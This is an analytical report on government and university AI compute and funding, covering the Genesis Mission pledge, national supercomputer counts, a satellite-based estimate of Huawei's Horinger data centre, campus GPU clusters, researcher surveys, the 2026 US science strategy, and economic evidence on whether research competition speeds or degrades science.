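In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, the programme to speed up science with AI. More than 15 agencies were to contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) has no breakdown by agency and no payment schedule.

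Some of the parts appear in AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics:

- The Department of Energy committed over $250 million to a first round of research awards.
- The Department of Defense was "on track" to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget.
- NASA expected to contribute over $100 million over the next few years.

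These amounts add up to about $1.85 billion, a little over a third of the $5 billion pledge. The largest part depended on a 2027 budget that Congress had not passed by late July. Without that part, the total is about $550 million, some of it spread over several years. The rest of the pledge may well exist, perhaps in areas such as health research, but the announcement does not show where.

Companies and other partners promised more than $800 million on top of this, according to the Department of Energy (2026). At least some of that is in kind, including Google's $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies bill for the use of their models. The credits and tokens probably cost Google less to provide than their list price.

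Published figures for the first awards also conflict. Mark Skinner, writing for the American innovation-policy group SSTI, described 278 awards that would share up to $5 billion. But AIP reports that the largest award, $60 million over three years for AI and nuclear energy, is about a fifth of the money for all 278 projects, which implies a total of about $300 million, or an average of about $1.1 million per project.

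Kratsios told a congressional committee that the pledged $5 billion would come from the NSF, NASA and other existing agencies, and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge therefore does not give American science an extra $5 billion. When committee members asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up, he said he was not aware of the details. The NSF awards well over a third of federal AI grants, so delays there could offset part of what Genesis adds. A fair test of the programme would be whether total AI obligations for 2026 and 2027 rise above the earlier trend.

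Other governments' headline sums are of different kinds. The European Commission's InvestAI plan of February 2025 aimed to raise €200 billion, about €150 billion of it from private investors. The plan assigned €20 billion to AI gigafactories, sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. That is roughly six times the value of all the European contract awards that Stanford HAI found for 2013 to 2024. Under the EU's older and smaller AI factories programme, the EU and host countries share the cost of supercomputers, some of which are upgrades of existing machines.

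South Korea's president proposed 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget. A one-year budget is closer to actual spending than a multi-year target, but this one also covers the use of AI in factories and public services, some of which Stanford HAI's American total would exclude. In 2024, India announced about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, and Canada announced C$2 billion over five years for Canadian compute. Private providers own the GPUs in India's scheme, and the government pays part of the rent, much as Chinese cities do with vouchers. Canada reserved up to C$700 million of its money to help companies build data centres. Britain allotted £2 billion to its AI plan in June 2025.

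In the Gulf, companies and the state are hard to separate. The Stargate site in the UAE is a joint project of OpenAI, other foreign companies and G42, an Abu Dhabi firm with state-linked investors. No public budget therefore has an item that matches the site's planned one gigawatt of capacity. Stanford HAI also lists OpenAI partnerships in the United Kingdom, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway, and notes that Nvidia usually builds its national "AI factories" with local telecoms companies.

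None of these foreign totals shows how much was actually paid, and a government can announce the same money more than once. Working machines are easier to check because large data centres are often visible in satellite images.

### Public supercomputers by number and by size

China had the most public or part-public AI supercomputers by 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The count uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing.

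| Region | Public and part-public AI supercomputers, 2010–2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and the Pacific, without China | 27 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

Europe and Central Asia had only three of these machines in 2018. Most of the growth since then came from EuroHPC, European countries' joint programme for buying supercomputers. North America's number grew nearly sevenfold over the same period. The figures are cumulative, so they may include machines that are no longer running. They also depend on how a country provides compute. India, for example, subsidises time on privately owned GPUs, which may give researchers and start-ups a lot of computing but add little to South Asia's total of two.

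The larger problem is that a count of machines ignores their size. Epoch AI's database includes a machine if it has at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it starts operating, so two machines from the same year can differ a hundredfold in performance and count equally. The differences are even greater between machines from different years. Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown roughly tenfold every two years. A country could rank first with dozens of modest machines from the early 2020s and still have less computing power than a rival with a single new one.

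Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

Huawei does not publish the site's capacity, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and a building can run only as many chips as it can cool. They identified the type, size and number of cooling units from satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove. This gave an estimate of 286 megawatts of power for computing across four buildings. They excluded similar-looking buildings nearby because these had too few cooling towers to house powerful AI chips.

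Next they checked whether the buildings were running. Water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that one was, and coloured "ghosts" in the images showed fans turning on several others. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in operation. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation, to judge which chips the buildings contained. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

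They converted these chips to H100-equivalents to compare them with American chips. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and the conversion divides a chip's peak number of operations per second, at 8-bit precision, by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the same method. Each 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, so the 105,000 newer chips provide roughly 80,000 of the site's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Peak speed is an imperfect measure because a chip does less useful work when it has to wait for data from memory or other chips.

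Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. The larger site has kept growing, and by 27 November 2026 Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger to about 5.5% of its computing capacity. Horinger's fourth building, due to open in late December, would bring it to 104,000 H100-equivalents and back to 7%. The basic finding holds, since even the top of the range leaves Horinger at about an eighth of the American site.

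Horinger is large by Chinese standards. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. In August 2026, Horinger reached about the size of the world's biggest AI data centre in August 2024, which had some 80,000 H100-equivalents. This two-year lag has more to do with chips than with buildings or electricity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that the total computing power of Huawei's chip production is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

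China's official national figure points the same way. According to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026), the country's "intelligent computing" capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second, and an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8-bit precision:

2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.1 million H100-equivalents

The official figure has no stated precision. If officials counted 16-bit operations, which chips perform at about half the rate, the same capacity would equal 2.2 million. Depending on the precision, the entire national total is between three-quarters and one and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2. Officials may have missed some machines, so this is a rough check on China's true capacity, but it casts doubt on the idea that a country with 85 public supercomputers must be ahead.

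Capacity figures also do not show how much of the computing is used or for what purpose. Since the building boom that began in 2023, many Chinese data centres have stood idle or run at a fraction of their capacity, and Wang reports that more than 100 projects have been scrapped. Government agencies around the world rent private machines through commercial cloud services, so privately owned computing can also serve public purposes.

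Most public machines are small because large sites are expensive. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the three working buildings at Horinger cost $6.4 billion. That is more than the US government obligated for AI in all of 2024, and more than the Genesis pledge's headline figure of $5 billion.

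## What universities have: computer inventories and surveys of researchers

Universities spend tens of millions of dollars at a time on AI computers, whereas a single large site like Horinger costs billions. The difference shows in who makes the leading models. Companies made 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. Universities made one on their own and five jointly with companies.

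"Notable" is a looser term than "frontier". Epoch AI compiles the list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations, so it is not a complete count. Universities also contribute to more models than the count of one suggests. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four of the 2025 models and the University of Illinois to three. Until 2014, academia produced more notable models each year than industry did, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), and academic researchers invented nearly all the core techniques. An important exception is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which came from Google.

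### How fast the gap is growing

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the high-performance computing (HPC), meaning supercomputers and large clusters, of more than 50 American research institutions with that of national laboratories and companies. It covers machines physically housed at an institution and excludes rented cloud time. The growth rates for 2020 to 2025 and their five-year effects are as follows.

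| Sector | Growth per year | Size after five years (2020 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 17.8% | 2.3 |
| National laboratories | about 43% | 6.0 |
| Industry | about 78% | 17.9 |

The change in industry's lead over universities is the ratio of the two growth factors, compounded over five years:

(1.78 ÷ 1.178)⁵ ≈ 7.9

If companies had 100 times as much computing as universities in 2020, they would have had nearly 800 times as much in 2025. The laboratories' lead over universities grew by a factor of 2.6.

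These rates are rougher than they look. Shu and colleagues give no yearly totals, and their figure for the laboratories conflicts with their own statement that the laboratories' peak speed doubled about every 18 months. That would be growth of 59% a year, or a tenfold rise over five years instead of a sixfold one. They also report speeds at different precisions, crediting Nvidia's Eos with 18.4 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision but listing it at 0.12 EFLOPS on Linpack, the standard supercomputer test, which uses 64-bit numbers. Comparing the first figure with a university's Linpack score makes Eos look 150 times faster than it is on Linpack.

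Industry's lead may instead have grown by far more than a factor of eight. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, much faster than 78% a year, and companies own most of that capacity.

### What campuses own

Harvard has one of the largest academic AI clusters in the United States. Its Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, runs 1,144 Nvidia GPUs, including 384 H100s and 424 of the newer H200s. Much of the money came from a $500 million gift by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Priscilla Chan. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that the university may spend $25 million on a second cluster of about the same size for all its researchers, though the sum was not settled by early October. That would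 be about $22,000 per GPU, which looks low compared with the roughly $59,000 implied by a similar purchase at Texas A&M University. Harvard may be planning to buy cheaper chips, or the $25 million may exclude costs such as networking.

| University | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard (Kempner Institute) | 1,144 GPUs, mostly H100s and H200s | Running in October 2026 |
| Florida (HiPerGator AI) | 1,120 A100s, an older chip | Running since 2021 |
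| Texas A&M | 760 GPUs of the H100's generation | $45 million purchase, under way in 2025 |
| Texas at Austin | 600 H100s | Purchase announced in 2024 |
| Princeton | 300 H100s | Purchase announced in 2024 |

Kempner normally limits each user to 16 GPUs at a time and each account, which several people may share, to 96. In 2024 xAI was training a model on a cluster of 100,000 H100 GPUs. A researcher with 16 H100s would need about 17 years to do one day of that cluster's work, and the whole of Kempner would need nearly three months. Colossus 2 is now about 15 times the size of that cluster. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs Kempner, told The Harvard Crimson that a larger cluster would mainly benefit projects that occupy many GPUs for months, which he said were "definitely absent from Harvard".

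Few universities can pay for a cluster out of one budget. About 70% of major American research universities run condo schemes, in which research groups buy a share of a common machine and get priority on it. At Florida, $1,200 buys priority on one GPU for five years. The group can also use idle chips, up to nine times its own share, but at lower priority. The university pays for electricity, cooling and staff, so the price covers only part of the cost.

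Harvard, MIT, Yale and three other universities jointly own a data centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts, where each runs its own section and lends out idle machines. A state programme plans to add three AI clusters there between 2025 and 2028. New York State launched Empire AI, a consortium of public and private universities, in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money. Its machines are at the University at Buffalo. The University of Texas at Austin hosts a computing centre that has over 6,000 active users and is funded largely by the NSF and the state. The centre's next machine, Horizon, was planned for 2026 and should be about ten times as fast as its 2019 predecessor.

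European universities seem better equipped than American ones because some host national supercomputers, such as Alps and Isambard-AI, built with government money for researchers from many institutions. In the June 2025 world ranking, Alps, which belongs to the supercomputing centre of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, came eighth with 434.9 petaflops on Linpack (a petaflop is a thousandth of an EFLOPS). The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI came 11th with 216.5. The leading American campus machines that Shu and colleagues list manage about 50 petaflops between them. The United States puts its largest public machines in government laboratories rather than universities, and the fastest, El Capitan in California, reached 1,742 petaflops. Germany's JUPITER, fourth with 793.4, also belongs to a research centre.

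In 2023, Fudan University in Shanghai opened a cluster with Alibaba's cloud business that could run a single job on about a thousand GPUs. Kempner's cluster now has a similar number.

### How a researcher gets time on a shared machine

Researchers whose own university has too little computing can apply to a public scheme. The main American one for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF started as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and with companies that donate computing. An application goes through four steps:

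1. A researcher or teacher at an American institution writes a proposal of a few pages, explaining the project and which machine or cloud service it needs.
2. Reviewers judge whether the project suits the programme, whether the team can carry it out and whether the request is reasonable.
3. The NSF and its partners match successful proposals with a provider, such as a university centre, a national laboratory or a cloud company.
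4. The project receives computing time or cloud credits, usually for up to a year, but no money for salaries.

In September 2026 the NSF launched an operations centre to widen access to computing power and other resources (Kelley, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, 2026). A permanent centre matters because a pilot that relies on donations can offer only what its donors choose to give.

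Europe's largest scheme is EuroHPC, which divides the time on each machine between the EU and the countries that helped pay for it. On LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, the split is even. A scientist can apply to EuroHPC for time from the European share or to a national body for time from that country's share. Staff at the host centre check that the software will run on the machine, and independent experts score the science. Successful projects get a fixed number of hours, which are free if the research is open.

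ACCESS, an older NSF programme, gives projects between 400,000 and 100 million core-hours on more than 30 systems. A core-hour is one hour's work by one processor core, so the smallest award would keep a single 128-core server busy for about four months. Competition for the largest public machines is stiff, but it is hard to say how stiff. Shu and colleagues put the success rate of the Department of Energy's main programme at 23% in one passage and about 9% in another. They also say the programme awarded 7.4 billion node-hours in 2024, which is more than 40 times what its two largest machines could supply in a year.

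Companies run similar schemes. Google lends academics time on a pool of more than 1,000 of its own AI chips if they publish their findings. In late 2024 Amazon announced a cluster of 40,000 of its chips for university laboratories and other researchers, far more chips than any American campus has. Academics who use these schemes depend on a company's goodwill and have to adapt their software to its chips.

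### Is computing what holds researchers back?

All this spending is based on the assumption that a shortage of computing limits academic research, whatever else researchers have. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University in Washington, tested this assumption in *Resource Democratization* by surveying researchers.

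They collected email addresses for 27,172 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences and 3,894 technical staff in industry, all in the United States. They ran the survey in mid-2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial replies. Of those who finished, 67% worked in universities and 29% in companies. Less than 2% of the people on the list replied, so the results could be misleading if those who answered differ from those who did not.

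Respondents mostly put people ahead of machines:

- Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to its success. The figure was 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.
- Asked what they would buy first if their budget doubled, 52% chose more researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth chose compute.
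- They had dropped or turned down projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never turned down a project for lack of compute.

Academics had spent less money on computing than people in industry, but Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference in the GPU-hours the two groups had used on their most demanding project. An hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one, so the academics may still have done less computing. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had outgrown their access over the previous two years. The respondents who already used the most compute were the most worried, especially in universities. The CSET team concluded that free public computing might go mainly to heavy users and widen the divide between them and everyone else.

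One weakness of the survey is that people adapt to what they have. A researcher who gave up on training large models years ago no longer has projects that fail for lack of GPUs. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". Such a researcher would report little trouble with compute, even though they chose their projects because it was scarce. The survey is therefore better evidence about the projects academics do than about those they have given up. Many respondents still saw a use for public computing. When asked to choose from five kinds of government help, 268 selected compute, second only to the 325 who selected grants.

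The survey's date is a larger problem, because it closed months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and companies began building much larger clusters. More recent accounts suggest that compute is a bigger constraint than the survey found, although none of them repeats the survey. Stanford HAI wrote in 2024 that academics with any access to compute typically had between one and eight GPUs. Sabatini described demand at Harvard in 2026 as "essentially infinite", but he helps to run the cluster, and researchers use it for free, which tends to raise demand. Compute probably limits more researchers now than in 2022, but a new survey would be needed to show whether it has overtaken talent as a constraint.

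### The contest for people

The two shortages are connected, because researchers often choose an employer partly for its computers. *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026), an opinion article by Steven Goodman in EDUCAUSE Review, describes job candidates who ask about computing before they consider an offer. Goodman is a technology director at Marquette University in Wisconsin, which gives him an interest in such spending, and he offers no data on how often candidates turn down a post because of its computing. Even a university with the money for new computers may be slow to install them. A rack of current AI chips draws 60 to 100 kilowatts, and older campus data centres allow 5 to 15 per rack, so a room wired for ten old racks may have power for only one or two new ones.

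The move to industry is better documented. Stanford HAI reports that new American PhDs in AI were equally likely to join a university or a company in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70% were going to companies. The average computer science professor earned $113,000 a year, against $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a firm such as Meta. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has since written of companies paying "tens or hundreds of times" academic salaries. A hundred times $113,000 is over $11 million, so he can only be describing a few researchers. The average gap of about three to one probably draws more people out of universities, because it affects nearly everyone in the field. New PhDs who join companies may still advance the field, but they won't be at a university to train the next students.

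Fewer researchers are also arriving from abroad. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and by 80% in the last year alone. About half of the total fall therefore came in that last year, though delays in recording recent moves could exaggerate the drop. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country.

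China has been training more of its own AI researchers. Its education ministry approved the first undergraduate degrees in AI at 35 universities in 2019, and hundreds more universities have added them since. Tsinghua founded a separate college for AI in 2024, and the next year announced about 150 extra undergraduate places, linked to a new college that combines AI with other subjects. The first of these students will not finish a doctorate for years, so China's present strength in research cannot be due to them. Chinese institutions contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, and Tsinghua and Stanford have each produced 26 notable models since 2014.

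### The American science strategy of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 Kratsios published *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a strategy for American science. Its first goal is to put "the individual scientist over legacy institutions". It also calls for more use of AI in research, closer ties with industry and full funding for the Genesis Mission. According to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026), research agencies had 90 days to submit plans to carry out the strategy's recommended practices.

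Kratsios argues that the present system wastes scientists' time and favours established researchers. Researchers spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork, and some grants take 20 months to arrive. The average age of lead researchers on National Institutes of Health grants rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. Industry now spends about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education combined, yet the NSF gives most of its money to groups led by a university professor. China has caught up with American research spending on some measures that adjust for its lower prices.

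His remedies include fellowships that students can take to any university, grants of five years or more, and small "fast grants" decided within a month. A reviewer could also use a "golden ticket" to back a proposal that a panel might reject. Some money would go to new organisations such as the NSF's X-Labs, teams of professional scientists and engineers who work on one obstacle for a limited time. Under the accompanying budget memo, agencies are to make it easier for students and small teams to apply for computing, and to rent commercial machines where that is cheaper.

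Chow (2026) reported in *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* that the government would redirect billions of dollars away from universities. Neither the strategy's summary nor its budget guidance sets such a sum. The $200 billion that Chow mentions is the whole federal research budget, much of which never went to universities. Kratsios writes that universities "remain essential" for training scientists and pursuing fundamental questions. Students with portable fellowships still have to enrol at a university, so the fellowships change who controls the money more than where it goes. Money for X-Labs, however, could leave universities altogether.

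Cuts to overhead payments are the clearest threat to university budgets. A federal grant pays for the research and adds a percentage, called overhead, for shared costs such as buildings and administration. Kratsios says overhead averages more than 40% at institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health, while many of them accept 10% to 15% from private funders. On $100,000 of research, a cut from 40% to 15% would cost the university $25,000. He expects savings from administration and wants the money to go to scientific infrastructure. But overhead also pays for the electricity, cooling and technical staff that keep a campus cluster running, so a careless cut could reduce the computing that AI researchers need.

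Critics object to the direction of the strategy and distrust the government behind it. 李 (2026) reports several of their arguments in *美呼吁对“僵化”的科学体系进行重大改革*, a Chinese newspaper article based on coverage in the journal *Science*. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist whom the president had dismissed from the NSF's governing board, said the plan pursued faster technology and neglected basic research, peer review and training. Democratic congresswoman April McClain Delaney said researchers could not work without universities' infrastructure, and feared that new organisations would win money through political connections. Neal Lane, a science adviser to President Clinton, expected officials to use the strategy to justify further cuts. Republicans on the House science committee praised the plan. In *New Trump Administration Report Sets the Stage for Further Political Interference* (2026), the Union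 of Concerned Scientists accused the administration of having already slashed funding, expelled experts and censored research.

The budget memo partly addresses Stassun's complaint about basic research by telling agencies to put a larger share of money into foundational work, including mathematics and computer science. But Kratsios had told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, so foundational work could still lose money. If its share rose from 40% to 45% of a budget that shrank by 15%, its funding would fall by about 4%.

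The strategy's treatment of foreign students is harder to reconcile with its aims. Temporary visa holders made up around half of the computer science and mathematics PhDs who graduated from American universities in 2024 with firm plans for what to do next. Kratsios regards this as a security risk and a sign that the country has neglected its own students. Training more Americans would eventually reduce the reliance on foreign students, but a doctorate takes five years or more. If the CSET respondents were right that skilled people are scarcer than computers, losing foreign students before those Americans graduate would harm university laboratories more than new GPUs could help them.

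## Whether competition among universities speeds research

The main reason to expect competition among universities to speed up research as a whole comes from economists' models of patent races. In a well-known model from Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm's investment buys it a constant monthly chance of success, and the first firm to succeed receives the whole reward.

### The arithmetic of a race

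Suppose that one team succeeds at a rate of 2% a month. Its expected wait is one divided by that rate:

1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 months

If several teams work independently, their rates add up, because any of them may be the first to succeed. Five such teams have a combined rate of 10% a month:

1 ÷ (5 × 0.02) = 10 months

This assumes that every new team brings its own resources. If the five teams divide one fixed stock of compute, and success is proportional to compute, each team's rate falls to 0.4%, so the combined rate is again 2% and the wait is still 50 months. The result is different if success is not proportional to compute, as the last two rows show.

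| Case | Rate per team | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 2% a month | 50 months |
| Five teams, each with full resources | 2% | 10 months |
| Five teams share one team's compute; success proportional to compute | 0.4% | 50 months |
| The same, but success rises with the square root of compute | 0.89% | 22 months |
| The same, but success rises with the square of compute | 0.08% | 250 months |

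The square-root case applies to problems where a good idea matters more than computing power, so many small attempts do better than a single large one. The last case applies to work that needs a large cluster, such as training a big model. Most campuses have little computing power, and splitting it further could slow that kind of work.

The 10-month figure also depends on the teams succeeding or failing independently. If all five try the same method and it fails, they wait as long as one team would. Nor does the figure include the effect of secrecy. In Loury's model, a team learns nothing from a month of failure, so it has nothing useful to hide. Real researchers learn from dead ends, and when rivals hide theirs, they repeat each other's mistakes. Competition tends to make people more secretive, which can offset some of the time it saves.

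Even where a race saves time, it may attract too many teams. Adding a fifth team cuts the expected wait only from 12.5 months to 10. But the fifth team has the same one-in-five chance of the prize as the others, most of it taken from them. It therefore has a good private reason to join even if the 2.5 months saved are worth less than its costs. In Loury's model, firms pay for their research at the start, so five firms spend five times as much as one.

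Universities don't fit neatly into one row of the table, since much of their competition is over existing grants and staff. This competition could still speed research if it made each university use its money better, and economists have tested whether it does.

### What competing universities do with extra money

In *The governance and performance of universities*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2010) asked whether universities produce more when they both run their own affairs and have to compete. They expected the combination to matter because competition would discourage universities from wasting their autonomy, and autonomy would let them respond to competitors.

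The five economists sent a questionnaire to 196 European universities and received 71 replies. They asked universities whether the state had to approve their budgets, whether they chose their own students and professors, whether they could pay professors of equal rank differently, and how much of their income came from competitive grants. The answers were so closely correlated that the economists combined them into a single index. A university one standard deviation higher on this index stood about 78 places higher in the Shanghai ranking of world universities. In a comment published with the study, the economist Bas Jacobs pointed out that this relationship seemed to come mainly from Britain, which is high on both the index and the ranking, and to a lesser extent from Spain, which is low on both.

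This correlation could run the other way, since governments may give more freedom to universities that are already successful. Aghion and colleagues therefore studied American universities that received extra money by chance, through the Appropriations Committees of Congress. Committee members can direct federal money to projects in their home states, often a laboratory or medical school, without a merit-based competition. Members rarely give up a seat, so most vacancies arise when someone dies or leaves Congress. The party then usually gives the seat to whichever state is most under-represented among its committee members. A state's universities can thus gain money because a senator from another state has died, regardless of how inventive their own state is.

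They followed 48 states and people born between 1947 and 1973, and counted the patents that each state's residents registered when each birth cohort was aged 26 to 35. In simplified form, they estimated:

effect of extra spending on patents = a + b × autonomy + c × private share + d × closeness to the frontier

"Autonomy" is an index for the state's public universities, "private share" is the percentage of the state's research universities that were private in 1960, and "closeness to the frontier" compares the state's earnings per worker with those in the best-paid state. All three of b, c and d were positive, which means the same windfall produced more patents where public universities were freer, where they had more private rivals and where the economy was more advanced.

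The effect of spending varied widely between states. In New Jersey, an extra $1,000 of research-university spending per person in the cohort raised patenting by 0.126 standard deviations. That $1,000 is more than half the average spending of about $1,800 per person. In about half the states, including Alabama, Arkansas and Kansas, the extra spending had no effect on patenting or lowered it. One standard deviation more autonomy increased the effect of spending by roughly a quarter of New Jersey's total, and one standard deviation more private universities increased it by about a sixth of that total.

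Competition accounts for less of this result than the study's summary suggests. The American autonomy index comes from a 1950s commission that rated how freely public universities could buy supplies, set budgets, and hire and pay staff. None of those items measures competition, so the evidence on competition rests mostly on the private share. That share has a clear effect on patents but no statistically significant effect on research universities' publications. Also, only the funding varied by chance, and states with many private universities, such as Massachusetts, differ from Alabama in many ways that the three measures may not capture.

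Another test used the size of the federal budget for competitive grants, which peaked at about $23 billion a year in the late 1960s, in 2008 dollars, and had fallen to just over $5 billion by 1982. In California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, the same extra spending had more than three times the effect on patents when the budget was $16 billion as when it was $10 billion. At $10 billion, roughly the average, autonomy had almost no estimated effect of its own. Universities that have to prepare good proposals for large contests may well get into the habit of spending carefully. But the budget varied by year and not by state, so anything else that made research more productive in high-budget years could produce the same pattern.

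Patents are also a rough measure of what universities achieve, because the study counts all patents by a state's residents, most of whom work for companies by the time they patent anything. Part of one state's measured gain may also have come at the expense of other states, if the new money drew scientists away from them.

### Why important proteins get worse work

Counts of patents or papers don't measure the quality of research. Quality is hard to compare in most fields, but structural biology is an exception. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to study how competition affects quality.

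To find a protein's shape, a scientist usually grows crystals of it, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more patient fitting give a better model. The archive supplies three measures of the result:

- the finest detail visible in the X-ray data
- how well the model fits a tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it
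- the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at physically unlikely angles.

The archive calculates or checks these figures with its own software, so scientists cannot overstate the quality of their own work. Hill and Stein combined the three figures into one quality score. The score is useful because it does not depend on whether the protein is interesting.

They start from a scientist who is choosing how long to work before publishing. The expected reward is:

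e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πw + (1 − π)l]

Here m is the time spent, r is the rate at which delay reduces the value of a result, P is the project's potential and Q(m) is its quality. The scientist finishes first with probability π and gets a share w of the credit, or finishes second and gets a smaller share l. More time improves Q but lowers π. An important project gives the scientist more reason to hurry because it attracts more rivals, and each extra month then carries a greater risk of coming second. Without that effect, importance would not change how long the scientist should spend, because P multiplies everything else.

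They measured each structure's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it in its first three years, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains about 18% of the variation in citation ranks. This is modest, but scientists can't fully predict a project's citations when they choose it either.

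The main sample has 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind. Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60% more likely to end in a race between teams, from a base of roughly 6%. Scientists finished them two and a half months sooner, on projects that took nearly two years, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The quality gap remained when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead researcher, so it does not come only from careless researchers choosing high-potential proteins.

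The quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Allowing for a protein's size reduced the gap by only about a tenth, but size does not capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with covering as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams had less reason to care about being first, and they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for everyone else. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall with potential equally fast in both groups. It fell in both, but much faster in the ordinary laboratories. The difference between the two slopes implies that competition shortens the work by about four months and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

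In the same comparison, the structural-genomics groups had less interest in beating rivals than the ordinary laboratories did, yet they worked faster. They took an average of 0.6 years to get from X-ray data to a finished structure, while the ordinary laboratories took 1.7. Much of the gap exists because the groups seldom stopped to write a paper, and their proteins were also somewhat simpler. Changing what researchers have to do before they share a result may save more time than giving them a rival.

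Structures that ended up in a race were finished about five months sooner than others but were hardly any worse, which fits the account less well. Hill and Stein reply that scientists react to the rivals they fear, and that whether a race was recorded is a poor measure of that fear. To test this, they ran a survey experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project that either almost certainly had a competitor or almost certainly did not. Those who imagined a competitor expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17, and their score for planned checks was 3.4% lower. The reduction in time is much larger than the reduction in care that people admit to, though few scientists like to say that they would skip a check.

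### The price of doing it again

A rushed result does little harm if the next researcher can add to it, but in structural biology they usually have to start again with new crystals. Hill and Stein found that later work recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, so they estimated the cost of racing by multiplying the number of structures that were solved again by the price of solving one.

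The low estimate counts only the 18,963 repeats that fully improved on the original, at $80,000 each, for a total of $1.5 billion since 1971. The high estimate counts all 54,816 repeats at $160,000 each, for a total of $8.8 billion. At $120,000 each, the cost the researchers think most reasonable, the total is between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

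The lower half of the range is more believable. The high estimate includes more than 33,000 repeats that didn't improve quality, which are hard to see as repairs. Some improvements would probably have happened without racing, because equipment got better. But the estimate leaves out the harm from waiting for better work. A first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the best version 4.1 years.

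Competition brought the first version of an important protein structure forward by a few months. That helps a biologist who only wants a rough idea of what the protein does. A chemist designing a drug needs finer detail, and about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of a common standard for that purpose. For the chemist, competition can therefore delay a usable structure by years.

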